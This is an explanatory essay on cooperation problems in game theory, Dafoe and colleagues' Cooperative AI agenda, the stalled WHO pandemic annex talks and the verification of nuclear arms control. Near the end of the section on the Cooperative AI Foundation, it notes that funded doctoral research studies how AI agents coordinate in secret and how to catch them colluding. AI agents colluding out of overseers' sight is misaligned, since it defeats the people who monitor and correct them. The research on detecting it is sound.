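# Arms control, climate change and other global cooperation problems as a reason for AI safety research

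## What is a cooperation problem?

A cooperation problem is a situation in which several parties could all do better by acting together but struggle to do so. Two rival states with large nuclear arsenals might both be safer and richer if both had smaller ones. Most countries would suffer less from climate change if they all burned less coal, oil and gas. In each case, a government has reasons to wait for others to act first, and agreements are slow to reach or break down.

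Economists, political scientists and biologists have studied cooperation problems for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers took them up more explicitly after Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), and some now count them as a concern of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Whether they belong there depends partly on why cooperation fails. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, gives the most exact account of these failures.

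### Common and conflicting interests

A "game" in this sense has players, choices open to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each possible outcome. Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how the players' payoffs move together. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the others', as when two friends want to meet and do not care where. Under pure conflict, one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess. In the mixed-motive situations between these extremes, the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a sale, but the buyer wants a lower price and the seller wants a higher one.

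Players usually have mixed motives, with interests that partly conflict and partly overlap. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, built his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* on this observation, according to *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the two men's Nobel prize in economics. Pure conflict almost never occurs among more than two players, because two of them can usually gain by cooperating, even if only against whoever is left out.

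Cooperation is worthwhile when it produces a joint gain, which is a change of outcome that is better for at least one party and worse for none. In pure conflict, there are no joint gains. In pure common interest, there are, and the parties only need to find them and coordinate. With mixed motives, the parties may fail to achieve a joint gain even when they can all see it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

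The standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play a game they had designed a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. In the table, A's payoff comes before B's.

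| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have conventional names. T = 5 is the temptation, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 is the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 is the sucker's payoff, which a player gets for cooperating with a defector.

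If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. B's position is the same, so both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Neither can do better by changing only their own choice, which makes this outcome a Nash equilibrium. The same argument holds for any payoffs with T > R > P > S.

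Neither player is malicious or confused. Better information would not help, since a player who knows the other will cooperate still gains 2 by defecting. The payoffs already include everything the players care about, including any concern for each other. If A cares enough about B's loss, the payoffs change and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Games in which each party gains by defecting, but all lose if all defect, are called social dilemmas.

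### When the obstacle is trust

Some failures of cooperation look similar from the outside but have a different cause. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of two generals who both think war is undesirable.

| | B chooses peace | B chooses war |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses peace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A chooses war** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here the reward (4) exceeds the temptation (3). A general who is sure the other will keep the peace wants to keep it too, so mutual peace is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual war is another, because the worst outcome for either general is to prepare for peace while the other prepares for war. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

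Even a modest doubt about the other general can be enough to prevent peace. If A thinks B will choose peace with probability p, A gets 4p on average from choosing peace and 2 + p from choosing war. Peace is the better choice only when p is above two-thirds, so a general who thinks the odds are even will prepare for war, even though both generals like peace best. Schelling thought that rational players who were certain of each other's payoffs would probably settle on peace, but not all game theorists agree. He also thought that a little nervousness could spread. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would rather the burglar simply left, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

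The economist Amartya Sen drew the same contrast for large groups in 1967. Hammond explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008) that Sen's "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, while in his "assurance problem" each player would cooperate if confident that all the others would. Hammond adds that anyone who wants the better outcome should try to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem. The distinction matters in practice because inspections and honest talk can settle an assurance problem, while a prisoner's dilemma requires changing what the players stand to gain.

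In real disputes the payoffs have to be inferred, and small differences in what governments want can change which game they are playing. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to mobilise troops over a patch of land. If giving up the land without a fight would be worse than war, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If war would be worse, they are playing "Chicken", in which each side wants to stand firm only if the other gives way. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Each game is best read as a description of a single mechanism, and one negotiation may involve several.

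### Many players and free-riding

Climate change involves nearly two hundred countries, and researchers often model problems of that kind with a public goods game. Four people each have 10 units of money and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If each person gives either everything or nothing, the results are as follows.

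| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |

If all four players contribute their 10 units, the pot of 40 grows to 64 and each player ends with 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. A lone free-rider, someone who enjoys the shared benefit without contributing to it, keeps 10 and collects 12 from the pot, for a total of 22, while the three contributors end with 12 each. Each unit in the pot becomes 1.6 units, but the giver gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.4. Contributing all 10 therefore leaves a player 6 units worse off than contributing nothing, whatever the others do. The loss is greater in larger groups if the multiplier stays at 1.6. Among a hundred players, the giver would get back 0.016 of each unit.

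Three contributors still do better with one free-rider in the group (12 each) than they would if nobody gave anything (10 each). In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a lone cooperator gets 0, which is less than the 1 that mutual defection would have brought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Philip Pettit with drawing attention to many-player dilemmas like this, in which one defector can leave the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Pettit's main example is disarmament, where a single holdout could subjugate everyone who has given up their weapons. One defector may therefore be enough to end an agreement to disarm, while an agreement to share costs may survive a few free-riders.

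People in experiments contribute even though pure self-interest implies that they would give nothing. A meta-analysis of 27 studies, cited in the review *Aging and wisdom*, found that players contributed 37.7% of what they held on average. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) used the game with the numbers above in a survey of 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants also said how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three players. About 82% gave more when the others gave more, 15% did not adjust, and 3% gave less. Many people therefore treat the game rather like an assurance game and will contribute if others do. It is unclear how far this applies to governments, because the participants had at most 10 dollars, pounds or euros (or a similar sum in yen) at stake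 and governments answer to voters and rivals.

### What can change the outcome

Repetition helps cooperation because a player's choice today can affect how the other player acts later. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma meet repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player who defects gains 2 once (5 instead of the 3 from cooperating) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). A player therefore does at least as well by cooperating if the players expect at least one further round on average, which requires that the chance of another round never fall below one-half. Robert Aumann proved a much more general version of this result in 1959. Lasting cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because endless mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists several factors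 that make cooperation harder to sustain, namely many players, rare meetings, a short time horizon, a high chance that the relationship will end, and delay in seeing what others have done. Most of these also arise in treaties between states.

Communication helps most when the parties' interests largely agree. In a stag hunt, a hunter who says he will hunt stag, and is believed, does best by hunting it. Promises help the generals less, because a general who secretly plans war also prefers a peaceful opponent (a payoff of 3, against 2 with a warlike one) and so would promise peace too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bare promise does not reduce the temptation to defect. Game theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make its promise believable because everyone can see that it will later gain by breaking it.

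An enforceable contract solves the commitment problem by changing the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so a guaranteed penalty above 2 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases. Somebody must be able to collect the penalty, and within a country that is usually a court backed by the police.

States largely lack such an authority above them. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that because no institution can make and enforce international law, a policy that would benefit everyone if others cooperated may bring disaster if they do not. Even states that are all content with the status quo can end up worse off than they need be. Agreements between states must therefore hold mostly because each state values future dealings and fears retaliation.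 The paper also describes when cooperation is likelier, and its conditions translate readily into the four payoffs: a low temptation, a bearable sucker's payoff, a high reward and a painful punishment. Cooperation is also likelier when each side expects the other to cooperate.

### The AI terms

A large language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers, reasons and acts through language. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, taking actions on the web or delegating work to other agents. Companies began deploying far more agents in 2025. The growth continued into 2026, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries.

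An AI system's principal is the person, company or state it acts for. Alignment means making the system pursue what its principal intends, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also applies the word to the intentions and values of particular communities or of society as a whole. Alignment in the narrower sense does not change the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that faithfully serve A and B each act on their own principal's payoffs, so if they play once with no way to bind each other, both principals get a payoff of 1.

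## What did Dafoe and colleagues argue?

Dafoe and colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in December 2020. Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wanted AI researchers to treat cooperation as a distinct subject, which they called Cooperative AI, and to help people, machines and institutions improve their joint welfare. That help would include tools such as better machine translation, AI agents that deal well with others (self-driving cars, for example), and new insights into how groups make decisions.

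AI research at the time leaned towards pure conflict. Its best-known successes in games were in chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are all games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues measured this tendency by sorting papers by keyword and counting citations. When papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) cited multi-agent work, about 10–15% of those citations were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Dafoe and colleagues call their sorting a rough proxy, and citations are more direct evidence of what researchers had read than of what they should study next.

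They also thought it was better to do the work early. Much cooperation depends on shared vocabularies, norms and protocols that are hard to change once everyone uses them, so the first widely deployed AI systems might entrench bad habits.

### The global stakes

Dafoe and colleagues rely on two main examples. Self-driving cars, which have to merge, yield and share parking spaces, illustrate the problems that engineers would soon face. Pandemic preparedness illustrates how much a solution could be worth. It is one of five global problems that they describe as having "stakes in the trillions of dollars or millions of lives", along with disarmament, avoiding nuclear war, climate change and global commerce.

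Dafoe and colleagues concede that problems such as arms control and climate change "will not immediately be the focal problems" of the field. They cite these problems to show how large the benefits of much better global cooperation might eventually be.

By then, COVID-19 had killed millions of people, and Dafoe and colleagues cite estimates of economic damage in the tens of trillions of dollars. They blame the world's poor preparation only "in part" on cooperation problems. Governments could gain a great deal by investing together in vaccines that work against many diseases, sharing data on outbreaks, pooling stockpiles and keeping trade in medical goods open. Dafoe and colleagues group the obstacles to this cooperation under four capabilities.

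### Four capabilities

Understanding means being able to predict what others will do, which usually requires some knowledge of what they want and believe. Sometimes this understanding is all that agents lack in order to cooperate. In one of the paper's games, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Row is happy with either problem as long as Column works on it too. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row's payoff is listed first.

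| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

If Row knows Column's payoffs, both choose C and get 1 each. If Row only thinks Column will choose C with probability q, Row expects 1.1q − 0.1 from C and 1 − q from D, so C is the better choice only when q is above about 0.52. If Row thinks the odds are even, Row picks D while Column picks C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. Accurate information about Column's preferences would have prevented this. Governments preparing for a pandemic face a harder version of this problem, because they must agree on a fair enough division of costs when the likely harm and the ability to pay differ between countries and are hard to estimate.

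Communication is the ability to pass on information that others can interpret and believe. To prepare for pandemics, governments need to be candid about, for example, whether an outbreak has begun or how well their hospitals are coping. But a government has a reason to hide an outbreak, because reporting it early may reduce trade and tourism. Dafoe and colleagues see some promise in cryptographic methods that let the owner of data allow one narrow use and keep everything else private. Researchers could then analyse patients' records without seeing them. Speed matters too. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow could take more than 12 hours to process, and the two governments later set up a hotline.

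Commitment is the ability to make a promise or threat believable, which the players in the prisoner's dilemma lack. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), if A binds itself to cooperate unconditionally, B defects and gets 5. If A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so B cooperates. A real example of a conditional commitment is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national vote once enough other states have promised the same. In a pandemic, governments come under great pressure to break agreements on sharing supplies just when those agreements matter. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that AI researchers could develop precise languages for writing contracts and algorithms for working out which commitments would help, and they mention disarmament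 as one area to examine.

Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that shape everyone's choices, from the custom of driving on one side of the road to a court. They can make a game repeat, link it to other games or change its payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. A global health institution, for example, has to be technically competent, politically legitimate and able to survive its members' conflicts of interest. People might one day specify what an institution should achieve and leave an AI system to design it. Dafoe and colleagues see a drawback in this, since voters may trust a simple electoral system partly because they can understand how it works.

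### Pandemic cooperation since 2020

Six years on, governments have changed the rules on pandemics but have yet to settle the hardest part of the negotiations. In 2024 they agreed on substantial amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and handling outbreaks. Burci (2026) notes in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* that the United States started that process. On 19 September 2025 the amendments became binding on every member of the World Health Organization (WHO) that had not opted out by July. The United States and a few other members opted out, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty, according to the South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries. The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, blaming the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of its members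 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026).

WHO's members also adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, but it has no legal force yet. According to WHO, countries can sign it only after they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that come from studying them, and it takes effect 30 days after 60 countries ratify it. The World Health Assembly (2025), the yearly meeting of WHO's members, asked a working group to finish the annex by its next meeting, in May 2026, but the group missed that date.

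The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. A country where a dangerous new virus appears would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return it would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. But the country cannot take back a genetic sequence once it has shared it, and the vaccine arrives months later, when every government wants it for its own people. The negotiators are aware of this commitment problem, which Dafoe and colleagues had described.

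The journalist Kerry Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that most of the regional blocs that spoke at the eighth round of talks wanted manufacturers to sign standard, binding contracts. Pakistan's delegate, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean, said that voluntary contributions or goodwill could not replace a legal link between access and benefits. The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised the approach as "transactional". Indonesia's delegate replied that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to.

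African governments have gone further and proposed a "federated model", in which countries or regions would keep control of their pathogen data and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before seeing any of it. One objection is that manufacturers may be able to get the sequences elsewhere, which would give them much less reason to sign. Pakistan answered that finding data somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get in return, as Cullinan (2026) recorded in November in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

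The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, though its co-chair reported significant progress, including on benefit-sharing in a legally binding system. Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They now aim to finish by May 2027, a year later than planned, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

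The talks support the paper's diagnosis in one respect, since they have stalled over commitment and institutional design. After nine rounds, the blocs seem to understand one another's positions quite well, so better translation or prediction would probably not shift them much. The blocs also disagree about who should get what, and even if they could write a fully credible contract, they would still have to agree on its terms.

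### Cooperation beside safety

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues listed safety among the established aims of AI research, along with fairness, interpretability (working out what goes on inside an AI system) and robustness. They recommended adding cooperation as an aim separate from safety. They worried that "Cooperative AI" could become a vague label that also covers "aligned AI" and "beneficial AI", and they asked for a precise scope.

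Dafoe and colleagues separate cooperative AI from alignment research by distinguishing two kinds of coordination. Vertical coordination is between a principal and its AI system, and the principal's wishes come first. Horizontal coordination is between two or more principals, or their AI systems, and everyone's wishes count. Alignment research is about vertical coordination, while cooperative AI is mostly about horizontal coordination. Cooperative AI takes the parties' basic preferences as given, so it largely excludes the work of aligning an AI system with its principal.

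Suppose a government with a large vaccine industry uses an AI adviser during a pandemic. If the adviser serves its government faithfully and recommends keeping every dose at home, alignment has succeeded, but countries without vaccine factories still go short. In the paper's terms, successful alignment gives the government and its adviser a pure common interest, which is the easiest case of cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues think alignment researchers had focused on control and paid relatively little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment.

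Dafoe and colleagues call safety and alignment the complement of Cooperative AI, since society needs both kinds of coordination to avoid outcomes that harm people. They also mention in a footnote a research agenda from the AI safety community that partly emphasises cooperation. But they do not say that disarmament or climate change is an AI safety problem. That claim comes mostly from other people, and it needs a further reason. For example, AI systems might make these problems worse, or "AI safety" might cover every disaster that AI could help to prevent. That definition of AI safety is so broad that it would include much of medicine and engineering.

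### The Nature commentary and the Cooperative AI Foundation

In May 2021, Dafoe and three of his co-authors took the case to a wider audience in a *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI* (2021), written with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. It opens with the claim that scientists must come to see AI as "deeply social" if it is to help humanity with fundamental problems of cooperation. The authors wrote that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms already dealt with billions of people but had little understanding of them.

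In the commentary, Dafoe and colleagues also say they believe that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), an account from the University of Waterloo, one co-author's university. Much of the case for a separate field depends on this claim, which leads them to call for dedicated work on cooperative games, social norms, and tools and infrastructure that help people cooperate.

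The same commentary announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The prospective trustees included Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield and Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic that year. The charity has described its motives more boldly than the 2020 paper did. Its profile on the non-profit jobs site Idealist, *Cooperative AI Foundation*, lists climate change, nuclear war and pandemic preparedness as problems of cooperation that AI will increasingly help to solve or make worse.

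The Cooperative AI Foundation has mostly funded research on more basic questions. Its first major grant, according to its *Announcements*, was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, which works on game theory suited to advanced AI agents. The Swiss funder added $3 million. A few later grants are closer to world politics. The foundation gave $213,707 to a Harvard project on AI for negotiation in humanitarian crises, which runs until 2027. It also funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop measures of how well AI systems can coerce others.

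By 2026 the charity was using the language of safety, though for a different set of problems. With Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA, it offered up to $10 million for work on the risks of large numbers of interacting AI agents with different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) asks how to ensure safety in a world with millions of such agents. The charity also chose 14 doctoral fellows from 240 applicants that year. Their topics, listed in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, include how agents coordinate in secret and how to catch them colluding. Global treaties are still mainly a source of motivation, as the 2020 paper predicted they would be in the field's early years.

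### The argument, premise by premise

Dafoe and colleagues' case, together with the claim from *Nature*, can be written as an argument with six premises, though they did not set it out formally.

1. The stakes in global cooperation problems are huge.
2. These problems go unsolved partly because of weak cooperative competence, meaning the skills and institutions that let agents find, agree on and keep beneficial arrangements.
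3. Competence gained on small problems carries over to global ones.
4. AI research can raise cooperative competence.
5. Raising it does more good than harm.
6. It would not rise enough without research devoted to it.

Research on Cooperative AI could be very valuable if all six premises are true. A single false premise would greatly weaken the case, and each premise that is only partly true reduces the benefit.

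Few people would dispute that the stakes are huge, but better cooperation could prevent only part of the damage from a disaster. Some people would have died of COVID-19 even under the best international arrangements imaginable. The relevant figure is the damage that cooperation would prevent, which is much harder to estimate than a death toll.

If competence includes every institution that makes cooperation work, the claim about weak competence is true by definition, because any failure of cooperation shows a lack of it. The claim becomes empirical if competence means something more specific that researchers could supply, such as a way of tracing who has used a virus sample. The pandemic talks suggest that such things are part of what is missing. They also suggest that some governments expect to do better without a binding deal, an expectation that no skill or tool removes by itself.

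Dafoe and colleagues rely mainly on human history for the step from small problems to global ones. They argue that people developed an increasingly general ability to cooperate and have applied it to personal quarrels, cross-border pollution and arms control alike. Because problems at every scale share a structure, they reason, insights from one should apply to others. But the paper's own two examples differ in how well cooperation is enforced. If a self-driving car breaks traffic laws by cutting in, police, courts and insurers can make its owner pay. A government that keeps its neighbours' vaccines faces nothing comparable. Methods that work among cars may depend on such enforcement, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that norms and institutions are better defined for some cooperation problems than for others. This premise looks like the weakest of the six, and the histories of arms control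 and climate agreements test it better than any analogy.

In 2020, the claim that AI research can raise cooperative competence was mostly a forecast. Dafoe and colleagues could cite working examples in translation and auction design, but little that had changed the course of a negotiation between states. They hypothesize that large and widely shared increases in competence tend to be beneficial overall, but admit that groups can also cooperate against outsiders.

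The last premise is the most dated. In 2020, AI research centred on beating opponents at go and StarCraft, so it was reasonable to expect it to produce little cooperative skill. The field now focuses on general-purpose language models, which learn from a vast written record of people bargaining, making promises and making peace. If these models learn to cooperate well without special effort, dedicated research on cooperation will add less than its founders hoped.

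### Why large stakes do not settle priorities

The expected gain from a project is the value at stake multiplied by the change it makes to the chance of success. Suppose that success in some global negotiation is worth $10 trillion, and that a research programme raises the chance of success from 30% to 30.01%. The expected gain is $10 trillion × 0.0001, or $1 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why a project with a tiny effect on a huge problem can seem worth funding.

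The small percentage could be the product of three estimates. Perhaps the programme has a one-in-ten chance of producing a useful tool, governments have a one-in-ten chance of adopting it, and the tool would then raise the chance of a deal by one percentage point. On these estimates, the programme raises the chance of a deal by 0.1 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.01 percentage points. If governments turn out to be ten times less likely to adopt the tool, the expected gain drops from $1 billion to $100 million.

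The same calculation can be done for diplomacy. Suppose the research costs $100 million, so that it returns $10 for every dollar spent. If another $100 million spent on negotiators and inspectors would raise the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, the expected gain is $5 billion, or $50 per dollar. Both calculations use the same $10 trillion, so the better option is the one that raises the chance of success more per dollar, which can't be inferred from the size of the problem.

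Stakes this large also make it too easy to show that the research is worth its cost. The Cooperative AI Foundation's original $15 million would pay for itself if it raised the chance of a $10 trillion success by 0.00015 percentage points. No study could detect or rule out an effect that small, and it would be hard to tell whether the effect was positive. If there is a 60% chance that the research programme adds 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance that it subtracts the same amount, the average effect is 0.002 points and the expected gain falls to $200 million.

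Timing also matters. If other researchers would have built the same tool two years later, the programme deserves credit only for what governments achieve with it in those two years. The case for the programme therefore depends heavily on the claim that cooperative skill would not come anyway. The citation counts in the 2020 paper offer some support for this claim, since they suggest that machine learning researchers were neglecting cooperation, and early work in a neglected area often achieves more per dollar than later work in a crowded one. But diplomats, lawyers and economists had been working on the same global problems for decades, and the paper does not compare what an extra researcher could add with what an extra negotiator could. Dafoe and colleagues also do not estimate how much AI research would change the chance of success on any of their five global problems.

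## Why is nuclear arms control hard to sustain?

Nuclear war is probably the most dangerous of the five global problems that Dafoe and colleagues named. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, and China has more than 600, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantling, the United States has about 3,700 and Russia about 4,400, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures cited in Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*.

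Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Most would starve, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Researchers dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but even a tenth of that death toll would be several times the Second World War's.

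Agreements to limit arms are rare. The political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713 across all types of weapons, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

### The security dilemma

Nuclear arms control is hard to sustain partly because of what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have fewer harmless ways to protect themselves. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies. The British saw Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at them and often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the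 British navy.

States worry even about peaceful rivals, because a government cannot bind its successors to stay peaceful. States that could survive a rival's cheating on an agreement worry less, because they can wait to see what the rival does.

Large nuclear arsenals reduce this fear in one respect. A side that cheats gains very little from fifty hidden warheads when both sides have thousands and neither can protect itself against retaliation, but the same fifty could decide a war if both sides had promised to keep none. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, expect a limit of a hundred weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero. So disarmament, which Dafoe and colleagues list, is a harder problem than a cap on numbers.

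### Why states miss better bargains

The security dilemma helps explain why states arm, but Fearon (1995) objected in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that it does not explain why they fight. War is costly, so two rational governments should prefer to agree in advance on something like the outcome a war would produce.

Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, A would get 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and B would get 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good as war for both. Fearon showed that such bargains exist under very broad conditions, and he considered three reasons why governments might still fail to reach them.

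One reason is private information. Suppose B has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 65%. B now expects 65 − 10 = 55 from a war, while A, unaware of the weapon, still expects 50. Together they want at least 105, but there is only 100 to divide. B could tell A that it is stronger than it looks, but a weak B would say the same to get better terms. Showing A the weapon would be more convincing, but it might also help A defend against it.

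Commitment problems can prevent a bargain even when both sides have complete information. A weak but fast-growing state can offer a stronger rival generous terms for the next fifty years. The rival may still attack now, because it knows the growing state will have strong reason to demand new terms once it is powerful. Fearon attributes preventive war to this inability to make a lasting promise, rather than to the growth itself.

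Fearon also considered indivisible stakes, such as which prince should sit on a throne. He found this the least convincing explanation for war, because states can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that such cases are really commitment problems, because a coin toss would settle who gets the throne if the loser could be relied on to accept the result.

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2% of world output, according to Coe and Vaynman. This spending is puzzling in the same way as war, because rivals could often keep the same balance of power at lower cost by agreeing to arm less. The obvious obstacle is that either side might cheat in secret.

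### How much detection a treaty needs

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how good inspection must be. Suppose two states agree to limit their weapons, and each keeps the agreement until it catches the other cheating, after which both arm permanently. A state that cheats has a probability p of being caught each year. Let d be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, so d = 0.9 means a payoff a year away counts for 90% as much.

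A government that cheats for one year gains T − R, the temptation payoff minus the reward for cooperating. If the other side catches it, it gets P instead of R in every later year. That loss is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than the loss multiplied by the risk of detection:

T − R ≤ p × d(R − P)/(1 − d)

Rearranging gives the lowest detection rate at which the treaty holds:

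p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)/(d(R − P))

With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1) and d = 0.9, the threshold is (0.1 × 2)/(0.9 × 2), or about 11% a year. It is the same for a government that plans to keep cheating until somebody notices. It rises steeply if the gain from cheating is larger or if governments care less about the future.

| Payoff from cheating (T) | d = 0.95 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.7 |
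|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 11% | 43% |
| 10 | 18% | 39% | impossible |
| 20 | 45% | 94% | impossible |

A payoff of 20 might represent a nearly decisive breakout, in which a state secretly builds enough weapons to dictate terms before its rival can respond. At d = 0.9, inspectors would then have to catch 94% of cheating within a year. If the payoff from cheating were above 21, even certain detection would not deter a state, because it would gain more in the first year than it could lose later.

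Detection also has to lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If only half of all detected violations bring a response, the required detection rate doubles. A required rate of 11% becomes 22%, which is still achievable, but 94% becomes 188%, which is impossible. A harsher policy has a drawback if inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply.

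### What inspectors see

States could detect violations by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman argue that they often refuse because inspectors would see too much. A team that checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

Inspections therefore have to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Suppose a country could safely accept inspections that catch up to half of all cheating each year. A treaty would hold if deterrence required catching 11% of cheating, but not if it required catching 94%, however much goodwill the negotiators had.

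In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. The formula above is less favorable to a deal because it assumes that a cheater gains a full year's advantage over a compliant rival. In their model, a state that detects cheating immediately is no worse off than it would have been without a deal.

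By 1996, Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, whose visits could also reveal how to attack Saddam Hussein. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was covertly helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether an inspection request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

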